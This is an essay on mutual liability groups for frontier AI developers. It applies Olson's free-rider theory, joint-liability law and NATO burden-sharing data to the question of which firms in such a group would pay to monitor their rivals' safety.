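# Large and small members in mutual liability groups: who monitors, who free-rides, and what this means for frontier AI developers

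## What is a mutual liability group, and why does it matter that members are unequal?

A mutual liability group is a set of firms that must each pay part of a loss that any one of them causes. The owners of American nuclear reactors form such a group under federal law, and all of them owe money toward the damages after a serious enough accident at one plant. In 2025 Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a similar arrangement for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a group should leave more money for victims and give rivals a reason to keep one another careful. How well it keeps them careful depends on who the members are, because a firm that would owe half the bill has far more reason to watch its rivals than one that would owe a fiftieth. Both benefit from any safety that results.

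### Ways of sharing liability

In the simplest case, a firm pays only for the harm it causes. When several parties contribute to the same harm, the law needs a rule for what each one owes, and Kornhauser (2013) compares the two main rules in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*. Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, each defendant is liable for the entire harm, although the victim cannot collect more than the total. Kornhauser gives the example of two hunters who fire at the same movement in the brush and kill a man whom either shot alone would have killed. The harm is indivisible, so each hunter is liable for all of it. American law applies the same rule to firms that fix prices together and to companies responsible for a contaminated waste site.

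A defendant that has paid more than its share can often recover the excess from the others through a right of contribution. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) lists this right among the details that any such regime must settle. The right is worth little against a bankrupt defendant. Suppose three equally responsible firms cause $90 million of damage and one of them has no money. Under several-only liability, the victims collect $60 million and bear the other $30 million themselves. Under joint and several liability, they collect the full $90 million, and the two solvent firms end up paying $45 million each.

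A mutual liability group goes further, because its members pay for accidents they had no part in. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), an American model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would authorize joint and several liability across the AI value chain, meaning the businesses that bring one AI product into use. Friedman's scheme would extend liability to competitors whose only connection with the accident is that they are in the same industry.

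### When the responsible firm cannot pay

The main argument for extending liability beyond the firm that caused an accident is that some accidents cost more than that firm is worth. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls people or firms judgment-proof if they could not pay the full damages a court might order, even if they could pay most of it. Shavell's example is a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person would lose $30,000 whether the judgment was for $30,000 or $100,000, and so treats the two alike.

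A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the size of the loss. Society does best when the firm minimizes x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. But a risk-neutral firm with assets y smaller than L can lose only y, so it minimizes x + p(x)y. It stops spending on care once another dollar would reduce its own expected losses by less than a dollar, which is too early because it ignores the losses that fall on other people. In Shavell's model, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and above that level care rises with assets. These results assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the accidents it causes however careful it was. A negligence rule works better, because a firm that takes due care isn't liable, but a firm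 with few enough assets still takes too little care.

The residual loss is the part of a loss that the responsible firm cannot pay. Without another arrangement, victims or taxpayers bear it. In a mutual liability group, the other members pay it, and each member's share is the fraction that member must pay.

Members can pay into a fund in advance, or they can pay a retrospective premium, owed only after an accident. The nuclear arrangement uses retrospective premiums. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each reactor site carries $500 million of ordinary insurance. If damages exceed that, every licensee owes part of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. The excess is split equally among all reactors of 100 megawatts or more (Congressional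 Research Service, 2025), so an owner of ten such reactors owes ten times as much as an owner of one. (Members owe this money once damages pass a fixed sum, whether or not the operator is bankrupt, so the excess is not strictly a residual loss.) Retrospective premiums let members keep their money until an accident happens, but the pool can then collect only what its members are able to pay at that time.

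### Why members would watch one another

Shavell lists extending liability to other parties as one remedy for judgment-proofness, provided those parties have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A parent company can give orders to its subsidiary, but a rival has to rely on weaker means such as inspections, agreed standards, and pressure.

Economists call it peer monitoring when members check and press one another to be careful, and bear the burden of doing so themselves. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, took the idea from the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which lent to self-formed groups of about five farmers who were mutually responsible for repayment. No member could borrow again until the group had cleared its existing loans. The bank's default rate was about 2 percent, against 60 to 70 percent at some other lenders. Neighbors could see whether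 a borrower was using the money prudently, which a distant bank could not, and joint liability gave them a reason to act on what they saw. In Stiglitz's model, two borrowers cosign each other's loans, and each pays a set amount if the other defaults. Cosigning exposes both to more risk, but when the set amount is small, the gain from better behavior outweighs the added risk.

Stiglitz's two borrowers are identical, though, and they learn about each other just by living next door. AI developers differ from one another, and finding out whether a competitor has tested a model properly takes skilled people and access that the competitor may not want to give.

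When one member pays for monitoring, others benefit too. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of a failure that would leave a residual loss of $10 billion, and three other members, A, B and C, have shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent of that loss. An inspection program that costs $40 million a year would cut the chance to 1 percent, reducing their expected payments by $100 million a year: $60 million for A, $30 million for B and $10 million for C. Each member saves the same amount no matter who pays for the inspections. A would come out ahead even if it paid the full cost, while B and C would each lose money by paying alone and do best by letting A pay. Benefiting from others' monitoring without paying for it is free riding, and the economist Mancur Olson predicted that in groups like this one the largest member would pay most of the cost.

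Stiglitz wrote that in a large group, each member would prefer that others spend the effort and incur the ill will of reporting an offender. Each member would also lose so little from a single default that it would have little reason to monitor even without free riding. His remedy was to keep groups small. He also expected borrowers to sort themselves by risk, with the safest teaming up first, then the next safest, until only the riskiest were left to join with one another. Voluntary groups would therefore tend to have similar members, but a group created by statute includes whichever firms are in the industry, whether or not they are similar.

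### Friedman's proposal for frontier AI

Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) starts from three problems. First, AI developers are judgment-proof against the worst accidents, meaning they could not pay the full damages. Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and an engineered virus could be worse. Second, developers are in a race, so a firm that diverts computing power and money to safety risks losing ground to one that does not. Third, regulators learn too slowly to keep up with the technology or the companies.

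The proposed remedy is modeled on state insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the obligations of a failed competitor. If a frontier AI firm causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, every other firm in the industry must help cover the rest. Friedman thinks the cleanest trigger is the point at which the responsible firm can pay no more, but that this is not always the best one. The bankrupt firm might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and technology might pass to a less scrupulous owner. Friedman therefore lists other possible triggers: a fixed sum, a percentage of the most the firm could pay, a decision by a designated authority, or exhaustion of the firm's ability to pay as the default, with exceptions allowed.

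Each firm would owe a share in proportion to its riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from inputs such as the computing power a firm uses, the number of parameters in its models (adjustable values whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) and its revenue from AI products. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation already uses a similar kind of formula to charge American banks. If an accident left $30 billion unpaid and the three remaining firms had risk scores of 50, 30 and 20, they would owe $15 billion, $9 billion and $6 billion.

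All three of those inputs measure size at least as much as danger. A large developer with excellent safeguards would score higher on each than a small, reckless one. With these inputs, the biggest firm would get the biggest share more or less automatically. Friedman gives a reason to doubt that size is a good measure of danger, arguing elsewhere that a rule that applies only above a fixed parameter count would age badly because new designs may become dangerous at smaller scales. A better formula could include test results or audit findings.

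Friedman expects this shared exposure to produce a good deal of private regulation. Firms might sign safety agreements with one another, submit to outside audits, and develop and share alignment tools, which help make AI systems behave as intended. They might also set up a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, as many of the largest American law firms have done. The insurer could offer better coverage to members that meet higher standards. An explicit antitrust exemption could remove doubts about whether competitors may cooperate in this way.

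The obvious objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears part of the cost. Friedman's main reply is the exhaustion trigger. A firm that must lose everything before its peers pay has, in effect, a deductible equal to its whole worth. If the law makes peers pay sooner, it can treat their payments as loans that the responsible firm must repay, and cut that firm off from government grants and legal safe harbors. Risk-based shares also help, since a safer firm owes less when others fail. Friedman adds that judgment-proofness is itself a kind of moral hazard, with the public now bearing the losses. The scheme would shift those losses to other AI companies, which can press a rival to be more careful. The more reckless they believe the rival to be, the more reason they have to do so.

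The reply about the trigger seems right, but under an exhaustion trigger, a firm that causes a catastrophe loses everything it has, as it would today. Its own incentive to avoid an accident is therefore about as strong as before. Nearly all the additional safety has to come from what the other members do, so the proposal depends heavily on their monitoring. It also works only for losses that are too big for one firm to cover but not for all the others together, and a $16 trillion loss would be far too big even for them.

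Shared liability also requires a credible threat of liability. Friedman concedes that if courts rarely hold AI firms responsible, their peers will have little to fear. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) makes this point formally with a model of contestants who may cheat and managers who share the fine. Splitting the fine suitably can reduce cheating if the expected fine is high, but splitting a low one never does and can increase it, because contestants have less to lose and managers still have too little at stake to stop them. Managers also have authority over contestants that AI developers do not have over each other.

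Friedman argues that every firm would have an interest in developing and sharing alignment tools that lower everyone's risk. But a firm that benefits from such tools might still prefer to wait for a competitor to pay for them, and the article does not discuss free riding among the monitors or differences in their size. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter version for an Oxford law blog, does not discuss them either. It says that all other frontier firms would pay and refers readers to the full paper of July 2025 for the rules on membership. Those rules will matter a great deal, because a narrow definition of "frontier" leaves a handful of companies with large stakes to pay, while a wide one brings in many small firms, each with too little at risk to monitor the others.

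### Three kinds of inequality

Members of a mutual liability group can differ in their share of the liability, their ability to pay it, and their position in the AI race. These differences have different effects, but they are easy to confuse because "large" can describe all three.

A member's incentive to monitor depends on its share, as the example of A, B and C shows. A dominant member is one whose share is much larger than any other member's.

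A member's share of the group's liability is worth only what that member can pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, clearly could. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors staying calm. The young companies have grown very fast since 2025, but a pool that mixes technology giants with startups will still have some members whose promises to pay are worth much less than others'.

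A weak member can also change how a stronger one behaves. Kornhauser and Revesz consider two firms that dump waste in the same landfill, one of which has no assets. Under joint and several liability, the other firm becomes very careful if it is rich enough, because it will have to pay for all the damage. If it is only moderately rich, it expects that paying for both firms would take everything it has however careful it is, so it dumps as freely as its partner. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a domino effect. It can also occur when each firm owes only its own share, but over a narrower range of wealth. Pommey (2026) shows that the way a law divides penalties among injurers matters once some of them may be judgment-proof, contrary to a standard theorem that the division is irrelevant.

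The third difference is position in the race. A leader is a firm that is ahead and a laggard is one that is behind, whatever their size. In 2025 OpenAI was a leader whose ability to absorb $20 billion was in doubt, while a company with enormous assets can trail in model quality. Position may affect risk appetite, meaning how much danger of a large loss a firm accepts for a possible gain. A laggard might skip tests to catch up, or a leader might skip them to stay ahead. In Friedman's account of the race, every developer has the same temptation to cut corners and the same wish that all would slow down together. If that is wrong, members could disagree about what monitoring should achieve, even after settling its cost.

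Whether a liability pool of AI developers could police itself therefore depends on who would do the monitoring and whether leaders and laggards would want the same level of safety.

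## Why would the largest member do most of the monitoring?

Around 1740, David Hume remarked that two neighbors can easily agree to drain a meadow they own in common, but a thousand cannot, because each tries to leave the trouble and expense to the rest (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*). Olson turned this observation about free riding into a general theory in 1965, and also asked what happens when some members of a group have much more to gain than others.

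### Olson's argument

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a shared interest do not naturally act on it when it is an interest in a collective good. If one member of a group gets such a good, nobody can keep the other members from enjoying it too. For example, workers get a higher wage whether or not they helped to win it. Each member therefore wants the good but would prefer that someone else provide it. In a mutual liability group, the collective good is a lower chance of an accident.

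Some members may still contribute if enough of the gain goes to them. In Olson's example, property owners lobby for a tax cut, and the owner of vast estates saves far more than the owner of a cottage.

Olson treats whether a member will buy any of the good and how much it will buy as separate questions. A member will provide the good alone if its own gain is larger than the whole cost. In the earlier example of a $40 million inspection program, this was true of the member with 60 percent of the liability. A member that buys the good keeps buying until its share of the group's gain from one more unit equals the cost of that unit.

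The member with the largest fraction reaches that stopping point last, and by then another unit isn't worth the price to anyone else. So the largest member pays for everything. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones and meant only that costs and benefits are out of proportion.

Olson sorted groups into three kinds. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone. An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough for members to notice whether the others are contributing. It may get the good, but only with some coordination. A latent group has so many members that nobody notices what any one of them does. It does not get the good without selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Unequal groups are more likely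 to be privileged, since one member may have a very large stake.

### The rule for a liability group

Let L be the residual loss, s a member's share of it, and p(M) the yearly probability of the accident when members together spend M on monitoring. The member expects to pay s × p(M) × L a year. One more dollar of monitoring saves it

s × L × (fall in accident probability per extra dollar).

The member gains by spending more until this falls to one dollar, so it stops there. L and p(M) are the same for every member, so only differences in s make one member stop later than another.

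Suppose five firms, A to E, have shares of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of a $100 billion residual loss that a sixth firm might cause and could not pay. The yearly probability of this loss is 2% × exp(−M/50), where M is total monitoring in millions of dollars, so every additional $35 million of monitoring roughly halves the risk. These figures are invented, and I assume that all five firms can pay. Without monitoring, the five together expect to pay $2 billion a year. Under the rule, a member with share s wants total monitoring of 50 × ln(40s) million dollars.

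| Firm | Share | Total monitoring it would want | What it spends | Fall in its expected payments | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $150m | $150m | $950m | $800m |
| B | 20% | $104m | 0 | $380m | $380m |
| C | 15% | $90m | 0 | $285m | $285m |
| D | 10% | $69m | 0 | $190m | $190m |
| E | 5% | $35m | 0 | $95m | $95m |

A's $150 million reduces the probability from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. At that point another dollar would save A one dollar, B 40 cents, C 30 cents, D 20 cents and E 10 cents. B would have spent $104 million if nobody else were monitoring, but A's spending already gives B more monitoring than that for free.

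The best total for the group is $184 million, the amount at which spending another dollar saves the five firms one dollar between them. Suppose they started there and split the cost by share, with A paying $92 million, B $37 million and so on. B's last dollar would save B only 20 cents, so B would cut back, and the others would too. As they did, A would find it worthwhile to replace some of the spending they had cut. In the end, A would pay $150 million and the others would pay nothing.

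A pays the whole cost of monitoring and gets half the benefit. This is a worse deal than B's, but A still comes out $800 million ahead and would be worse off if it stopped monitoring and nobody took its place.

But inequality also makes the group safer. Five equal members, each with a 20 percent share, would spend only $104 million in total on monitoring, and the probability of an accident would be 0.25 percent, two and a half times as high. Monitoring and expected payments together cost the group led by A $250 million a year and the equal group $354 million. The lowest possible total is $234 million. Any division of the $104 million among the five equal members would be stable, so the rule doesn't determine which of them would pay it. With 40 or more equal members, none would spend anything, as in Olson's latent groups, because even the first dollar would save the member who spent it no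 more than a dollar. The group's expected loss would remain $2 billion a year.

Set-up costs widen the difference. Olson thought the first unit of a collective good usually costs much more than later ones, because somebody has to create an organization. Suppose monitoring has no effect until somebody has spent $300 million on a testing laboratory and legal access. A would still gain $500 million if it paid for everything. A member with a 20 percent share would gain only $246 million before the set-up cost, so it would not start alone. The unequal group is still privileged, but the equal group is now intermediate and will have no monitoring unless its members organize.

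Olson identified one way to reach the best total voluntarily, which is to divide the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as its benefits. If A paid 50 cents of every monitoring dollar, B 20 cents and so on, all five would want a total of $184 million. But the other four would be worse off than if they let A do the monitoring. B's yearly cost, counting its expected payments, would rise from $20 million to $47 million. A could compensate the other four for agreeing and still gain, but the whole group would gain only about $15 million a year, which might not cover the cost of negotiating. Five equal members would gain about $120 million, so they would have much more reason to negotiate. In his entry on *collective action* (2008) in an economics dictionary, Olson was fairly hopeful about such cases, writing that small groups with enough time to bargain normally obtain the goods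 they want.

### Why smaller members might pay something after all

In the example, the smaller firms pay nothing. Olson called that result "much too simple", and other economists have since worked out when smaller firms would pay something.

Income effects can lead the smaller member to contribute too. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) describes two allied countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that are alike except that one is twice the size, and that both benefit from any defense either provides. Without income effects, Big Atlantis provides all of it. With them, a country that has already spent a lot on defense becomes reluctant to spend more, while its ally, having received defense for free, is in effect richer and may spend some of the gain on its own defense. Big Atlantis still carries a disproportionate share. If it provided exactly twice as much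 as Little Atlantis, another unit of defense would be worth twice as much to it but cost both countries the same, so either Big Atlantis would want to provide more or Little Atlantis would want to provide less.

Olson and Zeckhauser found one exception. A country that would spend all of any extra income on defense doesn't cut back when an ally does more. They thought this might hold in an all-out war, and pointed out that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American strength grew.

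To explain how many members contribute, Andreoni and McGuire (1993), in *Identifying the free riders*, recount a 1986 result from Bergstrom, Blume and Varian. If members have the same preferences and differ only in wealth, only those above a certain level of wealth contribute, and the rest free-ride. Andreoni and McGuire extend the method to members with different preferences. For each member, they calculate how much the others must provide before that member stops contributing. They then rank members by that amount and work down from the top until they reach one for whom the others would already provide enough.

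A simple case suggests that income effects would not change much for firms. Suppose each firm would spend 1 percent of its resources on monitoring if it were alone, and treats monitoring by others as an addition to those resources. A second firm then contributes only if it is more than 99 percent as rich as the richest. If the figure were 30 percent, the second firm would still have to be more than 70 percent as rich. Income effects matter when a good takes up a large part of the budget, as defense can for a country. For a firm able to cover half of a $100 billion loss, $150 million would be a small part.

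Rising costs seem more important. The example assumes that each unit of monitoring costs the same, however much a firm has already supplied. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that a small country can probably get a good deal of conventional military force by spending the first few percent of its income, which leads small allies to spend more than the paper's simple model implies. The same might be true of AI developers if skilled staff are scarce. A company can easily lend out its first few evaluators, but lending out the fiftieth may delay a product.

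If the cost of one more unit of monitoring rises in proportion to what a firm already supplies, every firm does some monitoring. Each firm monitors until its share of the group's gain from another unit equals its own cost of supplying that unit. That gain is the same whichever firm supplies the unit, so each firm's effort is proportional to its share. A supplies half of the monitoring, B a fifth, and E a twentieth. A still bears about 77 percent of the total cost, because it supplies the most expensive units. Whether small members do nothing or only somewhat too little may therefore depend on whether money alone can buy monitoring at a steady price.

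Members may also get private benefits from contributing. Olson and Zeckhauser give the example of Portugal, whose troops in Angola served a purely national purpose but could also strengthen NATO, the Western military alliance. They also concluded that distrust among allies can help an alliance, because countries that worry about one another keep larger armies. Similarly, a developer that tests a competitor's model gains experience it can use on its own models, whatever the effect on its liability, so even a small member has some reason to take part in monitoring.

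Olson doubted that A could make the others pay by threatening to stop monitoring. If A stopped and nobody replaced it, A's expected payments would rise by $950 million a year and E's by only $95 million, so E has little reason to believe A would do it. A also has less to gain from bargaining hard, because a small member will never supply much. Olson and Zeckhauser add that allies rarely want to drive one another out, so threats of expulsion are not credible. This argument is weaker for companies that compete in the same market, because they might be glad to see a rival go.

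Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, acknowledges that a large partner can sometimes shame small ones into paying, especially if the sums are modest, but argues that inequality makes it hard to agree on what is fair. In his example, four farmers who each graze four sheep on an overused common can settle on three each. If one farmer has three ordinary sheep, another has six, a third has a larger breed and the fourth has an elephant, each argues for a principle that spares his own animals, and the common collapses. AI developers could argue in the same way over whether to divide monitoring costs by revenue, computing power or safety record. Although an unequal group is more likely to have one member who monitors alone, its members will find it harder to agree on how to share the cost.

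### When everyone has to do their part

So far, we have assumed that the members' spending adds up. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* examines this case, called total effort, alongside two others that the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1983. Reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort under total effort, on whoever does least under weakest link, and on whoever does most under best shot. Varian's example is a city under attack, whose safety may depend on the combined work of all the builders of a wall, on the wall's lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one.

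Under total effort, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the monitoring. This extends Olson's result by counting cost as well as share. If A had to pay more than two and a half times what B pays for the same monitoring, B would take over the job. Varian also found that the member who does the work may not be the one who can do it at the lowest cost. If E could monitor at half A's cost, A would still do it, because A's share is ten times as large. Varian's model doesn't allow A to hire E, but real companies could arrange that if A trusted E's findings.

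Under best shot, too, the member with the highest ratio does the work, but here a second effort is wasted unless it is better than the first.

The weakest-link case reverses the advantage of having a dominant member. Suppose each of the five firms has a task that only it can perform, and the probability of an accident depends on the smallest amount any of them spends. E, with 5 percent of the loss, would stop at $35 million. Nobody gains by spending more than E, so all five stop there. Together they spend $173 million and leave the probability at 1 percent, ten times what A achieved alone for less money under total effort. Five equal members would each spend $104 million, leaving the probability at 0.25 percent, and that happens to be the best possible result for the group. (Lower levels are stable too, because no firm gains by doing more than the least active one. Varian considers the highest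 stable level the likeliest, since everyone prefers it.)

Which of these describes peer monitoring depends on the task. Inspecting one dangerous firm is mostly total effort, since more inspectors find more problems and it matters little who employs them. Designing a test for a dangerous capability is closer to best shot, because every member can use the best test. Weakest link fits duties that one member cannot perform for another. For instance, if all five receive confidential details of a rival's model, the details are only as safe as they are at the most careless of the five. A can usually make up for a shortage of monitoring at one firm by sending its own inspectors, so such a shortage is usually not a weak link. I therefore expect Olson's prediction to hold for most inspection and research, and to fail for secrecy and for each firm's own internal care.

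### Waiting for somebody else to act

Olson's prediction also assumes that A cannot commit, before the others decide, to spending nothing. If it could, B would spend $104 million, and A would expect to pay $125 million a year toward accidents. That is less than the $200 million A bears in monitoring and remaining expected payments when it monitors. A would therefore be better off leaving the monitoring to B, although the probability of an accident would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 percent.

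Varian proves for the general two-member case that reliability is never higher when one member moves first than when both move together. It can be lower because the member with the most to gain may leave the monitoring to the other. A would not do this if the next-largest member, B, were too small to be useful. With the numbers used here, A prefers to do the monitoring itself once B's share falls below about one-eighth. A member with half of the liability is therefore a dependable monitor only if it is at least roughly four times as large as the next.

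Such a commitment is hard to make believable, because even if A closed its inspection team, B might wait for A to reopen it. Varian's remedy is to have the member with less to gain commit first. If B had to announce its monitoring budget before A, B would announce zero and A would spend the full $150 million.

The risk that members will wait for each other is greater when a job needs doing only once. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Any one member can do the job for everybody, and each would rather do it than see it left undone, but would most like somebody else to do it. In the asymmetric version, some members gain more than others.

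Suppose one inspection costs $32 million and is worth $100 million to A and $40 million to B. The other three would lose money by paying for it alone. In two simple equilibria, or outcomes that neither firm would change on its own, one of the two firms inspects and the other does not. In a third equilibrium, each firm decides at random whether to inspect. A is willing to do this only if the probability that B does nothing, multiplied by $100 million, equals the $32 million cost, so B must do nothing 32 percent of the time. By the same reasoning, A must do nothing 80 percent of the time. A therefore inspects only 20 percent of the time, even though it has more at stake, while B inspects 68 percent of the time. About a quarter of the time, nobody inspects.

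This third equilibrium contradicts Olson, but it requires each firm to choose odds of inspecting that keep the other exactly indifferent, and it is hard to see why companies that can talk to each other would do that. The outcome in which A inspects seems more natural, because both firms know that A has more to lose. Olson considered that every member of a privileged group might hold back, each expecting another to act, but thought it unlikely that they would all keep making the same mistake. They would have time to correct it if the hazard developed slowly, but might not if they missed a single warning about a dangerous model.

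*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding people who could each do a job alone can make a system less reliable, because each relies on the others. Suppose an inspection costs 40 percent of what it is worth to each of two identical firms, and each firm decides at random whether to inspect, using the equilibrium probability. The inspection then goes undone 16 percent of the time. With five such firms, it goes undone 32 percent of the time.

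### Does a larger group monitor less?

The most disputed part of Olson's theory is his conclusion that the larger a group is, the less it will further its common interests. Oliver and Marwell argue in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that this holds only when the good costs more as more people share it. If a department of 10 people needs 5 shared computer terminals and a department of 100 needs 50, one terminal benefits each person in the larger department a tenth as much. But a bridge costs the same however many people cross it. For goods like that, a larger group is more likely to include somebody willing to pay. Oliver and Marwell note that when the power fails, somebody nearly always calls the electric company, and a bigger outage usually brings more calls.

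They also found that inequality helps by reducing the number of contributors needed. Suppose computer users want to buy a $125 program and would give $5 each on average. If everyone gives exactly $5, it takes 25 people. If some would give more and others less, with most within a dollar or so of the average, the 20 most generous are enough in a group of 100, and the 16 most generous are enough in a group of 10,000.

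A liability group differs somewhat from both the bridge and the terminals. As with the bridge, monitoring a dangerous firm costs the same however many members there are. But the benefit of monitoring is avoiding a fixed bill, and each new member takes on part of that bill, so existing members have less to gain. On this point, Olson's conclusion therefore holds despite the criticism. If enough firms joined to cut A's share from 50 to 25 percent, A would reduce its monitoring from $150 million to $115 million, and the probability of an accident would double to 0.2 percent.

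Esteban and Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* challenges it even for benefits that members must divide. In their model, groups compete for a prize, and larger groups are more effective if the cost of individual effort rises steeply enough, because spreading the work among many people avoids the hardest last hours that a few would have to work. The cost of time tends to rise in this way, but the cost of money may not if a firm can borrow freely. In the liability example, the number of firms makes no difference to the total when the cost of each extra unit rises in proportion to what a firm already supplies. Fifty equal firms would then provide as much as five, since each has a tenth of the incentive and does a tenth of the work. If costs rose more steeply than that, the fifty would provide more.

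At a steady price, however, the number of members affects total monitoring only by changing the largest share. If fifty small firms instead of four split the other half of the bill, A's share would still be 50 percent and total monitoring would still be $150 million.

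## Do the largest members pay more than their share in practice?

Military alliances offer the longest record for checking whether the largest member pays most, because governments publish what they spend on defense. Evidence on people and firms comes from laboratory experiments, a safety program in the chemical industry and an emergency-response company in the oil industry. Members do not have to pay for one another's accidents in any of these cases, so none of them fully tests a mutual liability group.

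### NATO in the 1960s

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on 14 members of NATO in 1964. If large allies carry a disproportionate burden, they should spend a larger percentage of their income on defense, not just more money. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its $569 billion gross national product on defense, while Luxembourg spent 1.7 percent of about half a billion dollars. Across all 14 countries, the rank correlation between size and percentage spent was 0.49. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.) Chance alone would produce a figure that high less than one time in twenty, and differences in income per person didn't explain the correlation.

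But the sample is so small that one country can change the result considerably. Portugal was thirteenth in size but second in percentage spent, at 7.7 percent, partly because of its war in Angola. The correlation rises to 0.73 without Portugal and falls to 0.36 without the United States, and a correlation of 0.36 is too weak to rule out chance in this sample.

Olson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern at the United Nations, which assigns each member a share of its costs. Among 97 members in 1961, larger countries tended to pay more relative to their assigned shares, with a correlation of 0.40. Assigning shares by formula therefore doesn't guarantee that small members will pay them. The evidence on foreign aid was weaker. The correlation between a donor's size and the percentage of income it gave was 0.77 in data for 1960 but 0.44 in data for 1962, just short of statistical significance.

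### Costs that allies divide by formula

Olson and Zeckhauser also compared two ways that NATO allies pay for defense. Each ally pays for its own army, but the allies negotiate fixed percentages for the cost of shared infrastructure such as pipelines and supply depots. An ally that agrees to another pipeline pays only its percentage of the cost. The theory predicts that this arrangement will reduce the burden on the largest member, and the figures for 1960 support this prediction.

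| Country | Share of the 14 allies' income | Share of military spending | Share of infrastructure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 8.8% | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| West Germany | 7.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| France | 6.7% | 6.0% | 11.9% |
| Belgium | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Denmark | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

For infrastructure, the correlation between an ally's income and the percentage of income it paid was −0.54, so smaller allies tended to pay a larger share of their income. Cost sharing was only one reason. The facilities were in continental Europe, and the host countries gained foreign currency and eventually owned the facilities. Infrastructure was also a tiny part of defense spending, so a small country could gain some prestige at little expense by offering to pay more.

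The contrast still holds. In 2025 the United States had 52 percent of the allies' combined GDP and accounted for 60 percent of their defense spending, according to NATO. But CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) explains that it pays only about 14.9 percent of NATO's common funds, under a formula based on national income. Those funds came to about $5.2 billion in 2025, less than half a percent of the more than $1.4 trillion that the allies spent on defense. A negotiated formula can reduce the largest member's share of a small bill, but it is less clear whether small members would accept the same percentages of a large one.

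### Does size still predict who pays?

The pattern that Olson and Zeckhauser found in the main military budgets did not last. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, review work from 1980 by Todd Sandler and John Forbes, who put the correlation at 0.32 in 1960 and 0.10 in 1975. It lost statistical significance after 1967. (Olson and Zeckhauser had reported 0.64 for 1960 from different data, so even the starting point is uncertain.)

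Sandler and Forbes attributed the decline to a change in strategy. In 1967 NATO stopped planning to answer any attack with massive nuclear retaliation and adopted "flexible response", which relied more on conventional forces. An army defending one ally's border protects the other allies less than a nuclear threat does, because the threat can deter an attack on any of them. As each country received more of the benefit of its own military spending, small allies had more reason to pay for their own defense. Plümper and Neumayer are not fully convinced, because a superpower that is better protected may be more willing to defend its allies.

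Later studies found that the pattern was absent for years and then returned. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found almost no sign that rich allies bore defense burdens for poor ones from 1999 to 2009, but first found evidence of it in 2010. Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, found clear evidence that large, rich allies were doing so for small, poor ones from 2011 to 2017. Kim and Sandler suggest that Russian nationalism and terrorism had made defense more of a shared benefit again.

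These correlations share a weakness. The United States would probably spend a larger percentage of its income on defense than Denmark even if NATO did not exist. Plümper and Neumayer point out that it has interests all over the world, stations troops in about 150 countries and operates roughly 80 percent of the world's aircraft carriers.

To get around this problem, they looked at how 12 smaller allies changed their spending between 1956 and 1988. They estimated how much each ally raised its military budget when the United States raised its own, and how much when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending. A response of 0.5 means the ally's budget grew by 0.5% for each 1% of growth abroad. They counted an ally as a free rider if its two responses added up to less than 1.

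By this definition, every ally except Portugal was a free rider, although West Germany's result changed in one of the alternative models. But the extent of free riding was barely correlated with size (0.10). Britain, one of the largest of the 12, had the lowest total at −0.36. West Germany's total was 0.63, Norway's 0.51 and Denmark's 0.37. When Portugal was left out, allies that bordered the Soviet bloc or lay a short distance across the sea from it did less free riding than the others.

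Plümper and Neumayer conclude that Olson was right about free riding and wrong about size. The second conclusion seems too strong. Their comparison leaves out the United States, and in the simplest version of Olson's theory, every member except the largest contributes nothing, so size makes no difference among the rest. The version with income effects predicts more free riding by the smallest members. Their method also measures growth in spending rather than its level, so an ally that spent very little in 1956 and then kept pace with the United States would not count as a free rider.

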